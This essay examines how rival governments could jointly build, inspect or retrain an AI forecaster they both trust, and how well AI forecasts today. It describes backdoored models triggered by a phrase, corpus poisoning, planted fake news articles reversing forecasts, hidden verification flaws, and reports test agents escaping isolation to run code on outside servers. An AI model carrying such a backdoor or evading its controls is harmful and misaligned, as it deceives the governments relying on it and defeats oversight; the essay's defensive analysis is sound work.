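# Jointly built and auditable AI forecasting systems for rival governments

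## What a shared AI forecast is and where a rival would suspect manipulation

A shared forecaster is an AI system that two rival governments consult for the probabilities of future events. Governments often have to bargain over dangers that nobody can measure directly, and each tends to bring its own experts and estimate. If both sides believed the same estimate, they could spend the talks deciding how to respond. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can now search the news and assign a probability to a future event, so they could in principle supply that estimate. But a government might not trust a system that its rival helped build. Carl Shulman, who researches the consequences of advanced AI, discussed this case in a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, using the United States and China as the rivals. Others have proposed ways to build such a system.

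### From a question to a probability

An AI forecaster needs a question with exact terms. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a test environment for AI forecasters, agents receive the question, the date they must treat as today, and the resolution criteria. These criteria are the rules for deciding afterwards whether the event happened, including which source settles it. Under the instructions, a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero, however good the reasoning.

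The system then gathers evidence. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) describes a common design in which the model writes search queries, retrieves news articles from before the forecast date, rates their relevance, summarises the best ones and produces several separate forecasts. The system reports the median. Commercial systems use more extensive versions of this process. For *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) rebuilt a leading commercial system, the AIA Forecaster, from its published description. Ten agents (copies of the model that search on their own) each run up to six searches and produce a forecast. A supervisor, also a model, reads the ten forecasts, searches a little further where they disagree, and replaces their average with its own forecast only if its confidence is high.

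An AI forecasting system produces a probability, usually with reasons. In *AlphaBet* (2026), the agent keeps a dated ledger of evidence alongside its probability. In the paper's example, the entries include a regulator's press release that supports "yes" and a blog rumour that the agent has marked as superseded, and the final forecast is 32%. In *LEAP* (2026), the model judges only one piece of evidence at a time and an ordinary formula combines the judgements, so an auditor can see how far each item moved the result.

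The same system can give different answers to the same question, because the model picks its words partly at random. When Lu and Zhang ran one small forecaster twice with nothing changed, its probabilities moved by six percentage points on average. Two governments that each ran an untampered copy could therefore expect their forecasts to differ somewhat, though averaging over many runs would shrink the difference.

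All this depends on a trained model, which consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Training starts from a corpus, all the text and other data on which the model learns. A computer feeds the corpus through the model piece by piece, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights a little after each error. Developers can then train it further by rewarding good answers, and Shulman suggests rewarding accurate forecasts. But he points out that there is only one history, so a model that has learnt from its mistakes about the 2008 recession has also picked up hints about unemployment in the same years, and its score on those questions then means less.

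Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, so any information the model has not learnt in training has to be supplied with the question.

A model's weights are stored in one or more files, and an expert cannot tell what the model will do by reading them. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. If two governments' hashes match, they know they hold the same model, but not how it will behave. Provenance is the documented origin and handling of every piece of data, code and model version. Training is reproducible if another party can repeat it from the same inputs and get the same weights, which would let a government confirm that the weights came from those inputs and nothing else.

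### States A and B

Two rivals, State A and State B, are discussing limits on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves on computers and networks. State A has the stronger AI industry. Both want to know how likely it is that, within two years, an AI agent acting outside its instructions will cut power in some country for more than 24 hours.

Honest analysts could disagree widely about this; one might say 2% and another 20%. The Industroyer malware attacks caused local blackouts that lasted hours, short of the 24-hour mark, according to UC Santa Cruz (2024). GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers a far larger event, a grid attack that does $100 billion of damage. It estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week, four orders of magnitude more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record.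 The main obstacle, on GovAI's analysis, is coordinating attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. But AI agents have made news for coordinating. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI got round the controls meant to isolate them and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* recounts. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote afterwards that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

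Whether the forecast is 2% or 20% can decide who signs a treaty. Suppose, with invented amounts, that each State expects such a blackout to cost it $10 billion, including the crisis that would follow, and that a treaty would halve the probability. At 2%, the treaty removes one percentage point of risk and is worth $100 million to each State, while at 20% it removes ten points and is worth $1 billion. If the treaty's limits cost A's large industry $500 million and B's smaller one $50 million, B signs at either probability, but A signs only at 20%.

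B therefore gains if A believes 20%. A gains if B believes 2%, at least while the talks are about how much A should give up, because B then has a weak case for strict limits. But if B has to give something in return for A's restraint, such as opening its data centres to inspectors, A would rather B believed 20%. B may also prefer a low number if the limits would keep it in second place. So neither side can check for tampering just by watching for bias in one expected direction. And since each side needs the true figure for its own planning, A has a reason to keep an unaltered copy for itself and give B an altered one.

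### Five places where a rival could bend the answer

A rival might first suspect manipulation in the wording of the question, because bending it takes no technical skill. The blackout question leaves open whether the loss of power in one town counts, and whether an agent is acting outside its instructions if a criminal has tricked it. Someone must also decide what caused the blackout. In November 2026 a run of outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase, and the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence could be responsible. According to IBTimes UK, the explanations that followed were a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity problem. A rule that relied on the first official remark could have given a different answer from one that waited for the engineers.

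Forecasting questions are hard to word well even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents refine 14,073 rough questions, and only 1,499 passed the checks for quality, ambiguity and duplicates. An expert who reviewed 100 of those judged that three had no valid answer, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of the data needed to settle it. Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions, annuls about 8% of them. If A or B controls the source that settles a question, it could cause the same problem as the shutdown by deliberately ceasing to publish.

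The guarantee here is a procedure in which both States agree on the question's text, the body that will decide the answer and a fallback body before anyone runs the model. They then put the question to the model in several forms and check that the answers are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) explains, for example, that the probability that more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035 and the probability that half or fewer will be must add up to one, and that two phrasings of a question about banana exports should get the same answer. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) builds a benchmark from such rules. A and B would also do better to ask for probabilities rather than advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models' recommendations shifted depending on whether the same odds were described as gains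 or losses, and the average shift stayed the same when the researchers replaced fixed templates with conversational wording.

The corpus is harder to police. State A could add reports that play down grid failures, or leave out reports that B finds alarming, and the model would pick up the bias through ordinary training. Omission is probably the worse problem, because B can search a corpus for odd documents but needs its own list to notice missing ones. The relevant guarantee is provenance. If every file has a record of origin and a hash, B can trace each document to its publisher and detect any change made after the two sides agreed on the contents. The two sides would still have to bargain over which documents make up a fair corpus.

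B would also worry about a backdoor, a behaviour planted in a model to appear only under chosen conditions. Shulman describes a model that behaves normally until it meets a special stimulus that would never come up by chance. In the running example, a particular phrase in the official question might make the model divide its probability by ten, and ten thousand test questions without that phrase would not expose the backdoor. Reproducible training helps because it rules out any change to the weights outside the declared recipe. But if the agreed corpus contains the harmful examples, faithfully repeating the training also reproduces the backdoor, and B still has to search the finished model. In 2024 Shulman was not hopeful about that search. He compared it to Russia or China buying Windows and trying to find every flaw in it, which is beyond their security agencies, and noted that people have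 hidden vulnerabilities even in open-source software.

State A might let B inspect one model and then answer the official question with another. If the system sits in A's data centre, B sees only the forecast number and cannot tell which weights produced it. When Zhang and Stadie changed the model inside the same forecasting systems, the share of forecasts that a planted article could reverse differed by 33 to 42 percentage points. A could also keep the same weights but alter the software around them, for instance by adding a standing instruction that B never sees. B therefore needs proof of which model and software ran. This could come from attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of the software and model it is running, or from a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. With either, B would compare the result with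 the hash of the model it had inspected.

The last opening, and the one most tested in experiments, is the evidence supplied with the question. Manipulating it requires no access to the model, so a third country or a private group could do it too. Zhang and Stadie wrote one false but plausible news article for each of several hundred questions about share prices, sport, politics and the economy. Once the article was among the model's sources, it reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that had pointed the other way and 74% of such forecasts on the other subjects, including 88% on politics. A genuine article in the same position changed the decision on about a fifth of the questions, while a false one changed it on half or more, so the effect was not just a response to fresh news. Thorough searching increased exposure. The rebuilt commercial systems found the planted article in about 90%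 of runs on the share-price questions. The AIA supervisor noted the thin sourcing in 29% of attacked runs, but its confidence was seldom high enough to overrule its agents.

Source labels did not help in Lu and Zhang's tests. The researchers attached the names of major news agencies, obscure sites or frequently cited outlets to the same false articles, and the forecasts moved by almost the same amount each time. A list of approved publishers worked only until the attacker forged the names. Lu and Zhang propose provenance that nobody can forge, such as news feeds that publishers sign. A and B could combine that with a sealed evidence file that both approve, and record its hash before the model sees it. Bosse and colleagues already gather evidence separately from forecasting so that they can give the same evidence to newer models. B could use the same separation to rerun the forecast.

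Sealing the file does not prevent a one-sided choice of true articles. To detect that, B's analysts would have to rely on the model's explanation, which is usually a fair guide to the articles behind the number. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) added one misleading article to each of 489 questions, and the model adopted the false evidence without mentioning it in only 12 cases.

### Accurate, untampered and believed

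These guarantees concern tampering, and a forecast can be free of tampering without being accurate or believed. Accuracy depends on how well forecasts match events. For example, about one in five of the events that a good forecaster rates at 20% happen.

An accurate record does not rule out tampering. The planted articles in Zhang and Stadie's experiments barely changed average accuracy, because the forecaster was right more often when the attacker had guessed correctly and wrong more often when he had not. A backdoor that affected only the blackout question would not change the record on other questions. Two years without a blackout would favour the 2% forecast over the 20% forecast by only about 1.2 to 1, because that outcome has a probability of 0.98 under the first and 0.80 under the second.

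A clean process doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Lu and Zhang built news-reading forecasters on small models. Even before any attack, these did worse than answering 15% every time, the rate at which the events in their set occurred. True but misleading coverage, such as a reported letter of apology from Volodymyr Zelensky to Donald Trump, caused some of their errors. Bosse and colleagues found that stronger models do better, but *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that adding recent news sometimes worsens forecasts, partly because models rely on rumours.

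People don't always believe what the evidence supports. Shulman's examples are vaccines and the age of the Earth, on which scientists of all political persuasions agree but much of the public remains unconvinced. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a set of proposals for AI tools that help people anticipate events, treats trust as the central challenge for such tools and also warns of the damage if people trust them too much. State B's leaders might reject a sound forecast of 20% because their own experts could not check it, or accept a doctored 2% because the system's forecasts had been accurate for a year. Shulman expects the problem to be hardest when one side is well ahead. The lagging side has little ability to judge the model for itself, and the leading side may refuse to hand over the weights because much of its leverage in the talks comes from them.

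## Proposals for rivals to build, inspect or rerun one forecaster

State A and State B could share one forecaster in three ways. They could build it together. State A could build it alone and let B's experts inspect it. Or A could build it and give B the training data and code, so that B could repeat the training and check whether it produces the same weights. People have proposed versions of all three, but seldom for forecasting. Most of the proposals concern AI systems that would mediate talks or enforce a treaty, or cooperation on AI safety research in general.

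### Advisers for every government

The writers who do discuss forecasts mostly leave open how rivals would come to trust whoever builds the forecaster. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, a blog post on how AI could help countries coordinate, Goldhaber imagines every government consulting AI advisers as the world approaches an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress speeds up sharply. During that approach, each government would have a motive to sabotage or attack its rivals' AI projects before one of them gained a decisive advantage.

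Goldhaber thinks good advisers would lower that danger if they used reliable methods for finding out what is true, and shared enough of those methods that one government could trust the reasoning of another's adviser. If an intelligence explosion is dangerous, every government would then learn this and know that the others had learnt it too. In the blackout example, State A could not claim an estimate of 2% in negotiations while privately planning for 20%, because State B would have seen much the same figure as A.

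Goldhaber also raises the possibility that accurate advisers would agree automatically, but he keeps the common method as a separate condition because AI advisers are not perfectly rational. The possibility comes from Aumann's agreement theorem, under which rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on.

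He lists several reasons for doubt. Companies that build advisers have an incentive to play down catastrophic risks from AI. Many groups will claim that their AI is truthful, and users may be unable to tell which claims to believe. There may be no way to confirm that the advice is sound. Trustworthy advisers may also take much longer to build than merely capable ones. Goldhaber also insists that nobody should build an adviser to promote a particular policy, because people would stop trusting it once they knew that someone had chosen its answer in advance. A government would suspect the same of a forecast from its rival's laboratory.

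Forethought has sketched a forecasting tool in more detail, under the name "ambient superforecasting". The system turns a user's ordinary-language question into several precisely worded ones and forecasts each. It then explains how these might differ from what the user meant to ask, and it can warn the user when its past forecasts on a subject have been poor. Forethought would base trust in the system on that track record. It also wants many people to have such tools, because it is harder for one party to mislead others when everyone can see a similar analysis.

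For A and B, a good track record would not rule out a backdoor. Treaty talks also need forecasts that nobody can fully score, because the two States want to know the probability of a blackout both with and without the treaty, and only one of those outcomes can be observed. Forethought's sketch of automated scenario planning is aimed at such choices. It would run hundreds of simulated futures, with one model acting as a "game master" that judges what each decision leads to. Forethought warns that any systematic bias in the game master would distort everything that follows from its judgements, and that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030.

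Forethought also worries that if forecasts keep improving as the user spends more on computing, richer users will forecast better and could use this to outmanoeuvre the rest. This worry applies even if both States hold the same untampered model, because a richer State A could run the shared forecaster a thousand times as long as State B could, on questions that A never discloses.

### The exchange between Wiblin and Shulman

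Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked Shulman how two adversaries could both become confident that a model's makers had not planted a backdoor in it. He imagined that the US State Department had a very good model for working out how to coordinate with other countries, for instance on AI regulation. He said it would be even better if the Chinese government trusted the same model, especially on dealings between the two countries.

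Shulman thought the answer depended on timing. Once the science of AI is textbook knowledge, each side can train its own adviser, and the problem becomes fairly easy. The hard case comes early, when a leader that is well ahead keeps its weights as leverage. His example was a lagging country considering a deal that would set safety standards for further AI development and give it a share of the proceeds. The country needs advice on whether to sign, and the best adviser available is the AI technology covered by the deal.

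One of his partial remedies is to have people whom each faction trusts help create, train or audit the model. He was thinking of American politics, where conservatives might more readily accept an unwelcome fact from Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company, than from a model they thought their opponents had built. The same could hold between countries, since B's leaders can decide whether to believe their own engineers even though they cannot judge a set of weights themselves.

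Shulman also suggested that developers might disarm a backdoor without finding it. They could train the model further to limit how it reacts to a hidden trigger, or have several systems vote so that one corrupted model cannot decide the answer. He presented these as research directions, and added that the ordinary software around the model can also hide backdoors.

Wiblin then proposed that both parties inspect everything that had shaped the model, meaning all the training data and all the later rewards for good answers. They could look for anything suspicious and then train the model from scratch to confirm that they get the same weights. He compared this to a way of checking ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the file that a computer runs. If several parties compile the same source code and get the same file, they know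 that the file came from the code they have read. Wiblin acknowledged that the two parties might refuse to hand over the data, and he expected this in many of the most important cases.

Shulman called this "a bit too optimistic", and his objection applies even if the parties hand over the data. Open-source software can contain planted flaws although its code is public, and even a record of every change to a program and every meeting of the team that wrote it would not necessarily be enough. But he thought such records certainly help, because the more information there is about how a product was made, the more places there are where a saboteur could make a mistake that reveals the sabotage. He added that B might use its own weaker model to cross-examine A's stronger one, which would not require trusting A's model.

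Training data is harder to audit than source code because nobody can read a document and work out how it will change the weights, and a corpus may contain far more text than any team could read. People miss planted flaws even in source code, where a programmer can work out what a line does. Even if the weights matched, B would therefore still need to search the finished model for planted flaws.

Inspection that can't certify a model may still deter tampering. Shulman said that if Russia or China found a single planted flaw in Windows, they could stop trusting all commercial software from the country that sold it. State A would similarly have to weigh the benefit of tampering with one forecast against the risk of losing state B's trust in every later exchange. This deters A only if B can tell a planted flaw from an accident and A expects the relationship to last.

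### What State A gives up when B checks

Retraining is the most demanding of these arrangements for A, because B ends up with the weights if the retraining works. B also gets the recipe, which would help it build the next model. The States could avoid some of this by retraining in a place from which neither can copy files, but they would then have to agree on who guards it.

A would give up less by letting B inspect the model. B's experts could question it at A's site or run their own tests on A's machines, without A releasing a copy. But B would have to rely on A's computers to identify correctly which model it was testing.

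Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined this trade-off for AI safety research generally, with the United States and China as their case study. They considered the risk that joint work would advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage. In Shulman's account, the leading state is reluctant because it might help a rival catch up. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues compared several areas of work by argument, without measuring the risks, and judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or joint testing of models.

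Bucknall and colleagues distinguish verification from testing. Verification confirms or refutes a claim that someone has already made, such as "this dataset produced this model", while testing uncovers something new about a system. Retraining the forecaster is verification, so it falls in the category that is easier to research jointly, though retraining a real model reveals A's secrets. Searching the forecaster for backdoors is testing. It may require privileged access to the model, and the techniques for drawing out a model's best performance can help a rival improve its own. One example they give is the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a simple way to get better answers from a language model and which developers have since built into some of their systems.

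Checks can also leak information unrelated to the claim. An inspector who visits a data centre to confirm its computing power may also learn how its security works. The paper proposes fixing in advance what an inspector may observe, as the Open Skies Treaty did when it limited surveillance flights to certified sensors of a set resolution. For the forecaster, A and B could agree that B's inspectors may confirm a hash and a list of data sources and see nothing else. This would protect A well but leave B unable to look for hidden behaviour.

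Bucknall and colleagues warn that one party could hide flaws in a jointly developed checking method so that it can later pretend to comply. They call these flaws "verification backdoors". Suppose that engineers from A and B write the program that confirms whether the official forecast came from the approved model. If A's engineers hide a flaw in it, A could get a different model approved whenever it wished, and B would be worse off than with no program because it would believe the result. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Shulman's point about open-source software applies here too, though a small checking program is far easier to examine than Windows.

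An AI auditor could also check A's confidential training records on behalf of both States. They would agree on a list of questions, and the auditor would go through the records, report its answers to both States and then have its copy of the records deleted. B would learn whether, say, A had removed any reports on grid failures from the corpus, without seeing the corpus. But B would need to trust the auditor, which is itself an AI system, so this would help only if the auditor is simpler than the forecaster or B already trusts it for some other reason.

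Some people propose reducing secrecy between the rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, discussed a successor called *AI 2040* on a Lawfare podcast. It proposes that the United States and China become extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither feels it has to race. A would then lose little if a forecaster were inspected. But A and B would already have made the most difficult agreement, which they wanted the forecaster partly to help them reach.

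A more modest option is for State A to build the forecaster on a model well behind its best, which would reveal little that State B could not get elsewhere. The forecaster would be less accurate, since Bosse and colleagues found that stronger models forecast better. State B would also suspect, probably correctly, that State A was consulting a better forecaster in private.

### Building the system together

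Joint building does the most to give each side people it trusts inside the project. Shulman said that states developing AI systems together under a treaty would need to be sure that the system would not betray the project on behalf of one of them. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, he observed that election supervisors in the United States include members of both parties because a referee from one party would not carry much weight. He wanted different factions to jointly audit AI systems with police or military powers, and a large majority to approve the systems' principles. With only two rival states, neither can outvote the other, so each would need a veto over the corpus, the code and the final model. A veto protects each state from a biased corpus, but it also lets that state delay the forecaster for as long as it likes how the talks are going.

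The 2025 paper on rivals lists advantages of shared computing facilities. States could split the cost, as they did for the International Space Station, and use the same machines to test methods for verifying computations. Each could also notice more easily if the other made dangerous progress there. But a collaborator could plant a backdoor in the shared equipment or software. When A builds alone, only B has to worry about sabotage by the other side, but in a joint project both do.

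Bucknall and colleagues point out that estimating the danger of AI hacking to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which governments may not want to show a rival. For the blackout question, a good forecast of a two-day power cut would draw on which substations are weak and which control systems lack updates. State A will not put a list of these weaknesses into a corpus that B can read, and B will withhold its own. The jointly built forecaster would therefore work from poorer evidence than either government has about itself. Forethought's design allows users to supply private data, so each State could add its secrets privately, but the two would then get different forecasts and again lack a shared one.

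Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes an international project focused on AI that helps human decision-makers keep up with fast technological change. A shared forecaster would fit that purpose. Companies outside the project could still do cutting-edge research and profit from it, which Forethought thinks would make the project more acceptable to industry. This would also ease A's reluctance, because A's companies would keep their most advanced models outside the joint project. B would still not know whether the joint model was clean.

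### Secure joint construction, mediators and enforcers

The most literal form of joint building is secure joint construction, an older idea about how AI systems could cooperate. Two AIs that cannot read each other's intentions bargain until they agree on one decision procedure. They build a new AI that follows it, and each watches the construction to make sure that the other adds nothing secretly. Both then hand their resources to the new AI and shut down.

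The prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, shows why it could work. In one version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

A service could also build machines from the programs players submit, building only one machine if the programs are identical. Each player may let a machine make its move. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if both players have handed over their moves and defects otherwise. If both hand over, each gets 3. If only one hands over, the machine defects, and the other player gets at most 1. So neither has a reason to hold back if the other hands over. But if both ignore the service and defect, neither gains by changing course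 alone, so they still have to agree to use it.

The result depends on a service that builds exactly what the players submit, and on both players knowing that it does. States A and B have no such service. They also cannot write a forecaster as a short program that both can read. They would agree on a corpus and training code, and the model's behaviour would appear only after training. One state could have subtly sabotaged the model through data that the other had approved.

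In 2026 the idea returned in a more ambitious form, in arguments that AI could end rivalry between great powers. Rivals often keep arming or go to war because neither can rely on the other's promises. A jointly built AI that controlled weapons and followed fixed rules could hold both to a settlement. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, which classifies the ways advanced AI systems could bind themselves, credible commitments can stabilise agreements that benefit both sides but can also make threats more effective. Advanced AI systems might train an enforcer together, inspect each other's weights or keep the weights in joint custody. They could not tell from the weights alone how the enforcer would behave, and each tool they used for checking would itself need checking.

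Perfect verification may not be necessary if an agreement is much better than the alternative. In the blackout example, suppose State A's own experts estimate 2% and the shared forecaster gives 20%. State A believes that 2% is right if B has tampered with the forecaster and 20% is right if not. The treaty is worth $1 billion to A at 20% and $100 million at 2%, and it costs A $500 million. If A puts the chance of tampering at one in three, the treaty is worth $700 million on average and A should sign. A should refuse only if it puts that chance above about 56%.

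But B can make the same calculation. If A will sign despite strong suspicion, B has more to gain by tampering, which should make A more suspicious. Some checking is therefore still necessary, enough to make tampering risky for B. The case for signing despite suspicion is stronger for a forecaster than for an enforcer. A government that receives a rigged forecast still has its own experts and weapons, and it can change its mind, whereas a backdoor in an enforcer may let one side turn the weapons on the other. A check that is too weak for an enforcer could be good enough for a forecaster.

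Other proposals would use the AI as a mediator. Each State would send its true bargaining position, encrypted, to a language model running in protected hardware. The model would report only whether a deal was possible and, if so, its minimum terms, and the system would then delete what it had received. Neither side would learn the other's position from a failed attempt. A mediator requires more trust than a forecaster because it has to keep secrets as well as reason fairly. Its fairness is also harder to test, because people can't score a proposed compromise against later events as they can at least some of a forecaster's probabilities.

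A shared forecaster is therefore the least dangerous of these systems to get wrong. The three ways of making one differ mainly in how much each State must reveal.

| Arrangement | What the States must disclose | Who can check | What stays unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B build it together | The data and methods that each contributes; both hold the weights | Engineers from both States, at every stage | That neither team planted a hidden behaviour; that the secrets each State held back would not have changed the forecast |
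| A builds it and B inspects it | Access to the model, perhaps under supervision, and as much of the training record as A will release | B's experts, within limits that A accepts | That the weights came from the declared data; that the model has no hidden behaviour; that A uses the inspected model for the official forecast |
| A builds it and B retrains it | All data, code and training settings, and in effect the weights | Any party that has all the ingredients and enough computing power | That the agreed data contains no planted behaviour; that A uses the same model for the official forecast, unless B runs its own copy |

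## How well AI systems forecast the events that governments care about

Neither State has a reason to pay for any of these arrangements unless the forecaster predicts well. In late 2026 the best AI forecasters do about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Treaty talks often depend on rarer and slower events, and there is much less evidence about how well AI forecasts those.

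### Scoring a probability

Most tests of forecasters use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.2 scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. Testers average the scores over many questions, and lower is better. Forecasting 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

The score gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If an event has a 20% chance, a forecaster who says 20% can expect an average score of 0.16 (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), while one who says 10% can expect a worse 0.17. Any error in the probability raises the expected score by the square of the error, here 0.1² = 0.01.

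A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Calibration alone is not very useful. If 20 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who gives each a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). A second forecaster gives 80% to 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 happen. This forecaster is also calibrated but scores 0.07, because the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

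The Brier score is a poor way to judge forecasts of rare dangers because it squares errors, which makes small ones tiny. A forecaster who says 2% when the true probability is 4% scores only 0.0004 worse per question on average than one who says 4%, although the danger is twice as large as stated.

### Level with the best people over a few months

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of AI forecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions cover only events whose outcomes are unknown when the forecasts are submitted. Half of each overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half comes from "market" questions, which the Institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

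The human standard is the superforecaster, a person with one of the best records in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study led by Barbara Mellers, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. In 2024, the Institute put 200 ForecastBench questions to people and models, and expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model.

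That gap had mostly closed by July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system combines several models and has another model review their reasoning. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall in early July, according to Lightning Rod Labs, a company that builds forecasting models. The median scored 69.3 on a scale where, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 0 is maximally wrong, 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect.

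AI systems did best on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. Looking up a lot of data helps on these questions. Cassi's system also passed the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first AI to do so. This result is more significant because market questions more often require judgement about one-off events.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim that AI systems match superforecasters. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the Institute compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts collected once, in 2024, on different questions. The Institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but each adjustment adds uncertainty. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters surveyed by the company pointed out that if enough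 systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the Institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Part of the AI systems' success also comes from copying existing estimates. The 2026 paper *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* compared leading systems on 400 past ForecastBench questions with a rule that uses no language model. The rule repeats the crowd's estimate on market questions and the historical rate on dataset questions. Only the system the paper introduced beat the rule by a statistically significant margin overall. Many of the questions that States A and B care about would have no crowd estimate to copy.

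In the spring 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, 173 AI forecasters ("bots") answered 297 questions that resolved between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 of the same questions at the same time, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. Metaculus then compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. On a logarithmic scale where zero is a tie, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier they had scored −20.03, which means roughly that they gave a fifth less probability than the Pros to what actually happened.

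The newest result, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is closer still, with a score of −0.26 that is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Adding weaker bots did not help, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. In July, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning that Cup at 15%, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches.

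Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, expect progress to stop near the current level. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. If they are right, a shared forecaster would be little more accurate than a good team of A's or B's own analysts, and its value would come from both sides accepting the same forecast.

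### Why good scores may not persuade a rival

State B could accept all of these results and still doubt the forecaster on blackouts. The tournament questions mostly cover the next few months, while the blackout question covers two years, concerns something that has never happened, and depends on how AI develops.

B could also suspect that the system has seen the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that many claims of human-level forecasting are hard to trust because information from after the forecast date leaks into the test. This is a danger mainly in backtests, in which a developer asks a model about past events and tells it to pretend they haven't happened yet. Developers are drawn to backtests because they get a score at once. Hindustan Times explains that forecasting companies also use them for tuning, by giving a bot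 a snapshot of old data, changing its instructions and running it again on the same question.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, separates two kinds of leak, and cleaning the snapshot prevents only the first. In the first, a model receives data that did not exist on the forecast date, such as the revised version of an economic statistic. A careful tester can prevent this by rebuilding the data exactly as it stood on that date. In the second, the model trained on text written after the event, so its weights may already contain the answer. No change to the test questions will remove this leak.

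This kind of leak is hard even to detect. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) studies models that read old central bank statements. A model trained on later news could "predict" from a 2021 statement that inflation was about to rise because its training data covered the rise. One check is to give the model the date without the statement and ask what happened next. A model that answers correctly must have learnt the outcome from later text. Another check is to compare versions of one model whose training data ended at different times. Within a single year, however, the outcomes varied too little to show whether a model had memorised individual quarters. If A offered B a backtest on past blackouts and cyberattacks, B would have the same difficulty, and A might have put the answers in the corpus deliberately.

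Forecasting AI progress is a further problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) describes AI progress as an anomaly that both human and machine forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. Earlier in the year, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, during 2026. Some experts regard these misses as one error repeated across many questions, since AI abilities tend to rise together. Others suspect the forecasters' method, which is usually to start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. This works badly when the technology is changing fast. The blackout question depends on the skill of AI agents, so a shared forecaster could lead both governments to agree on a probability that is too low.

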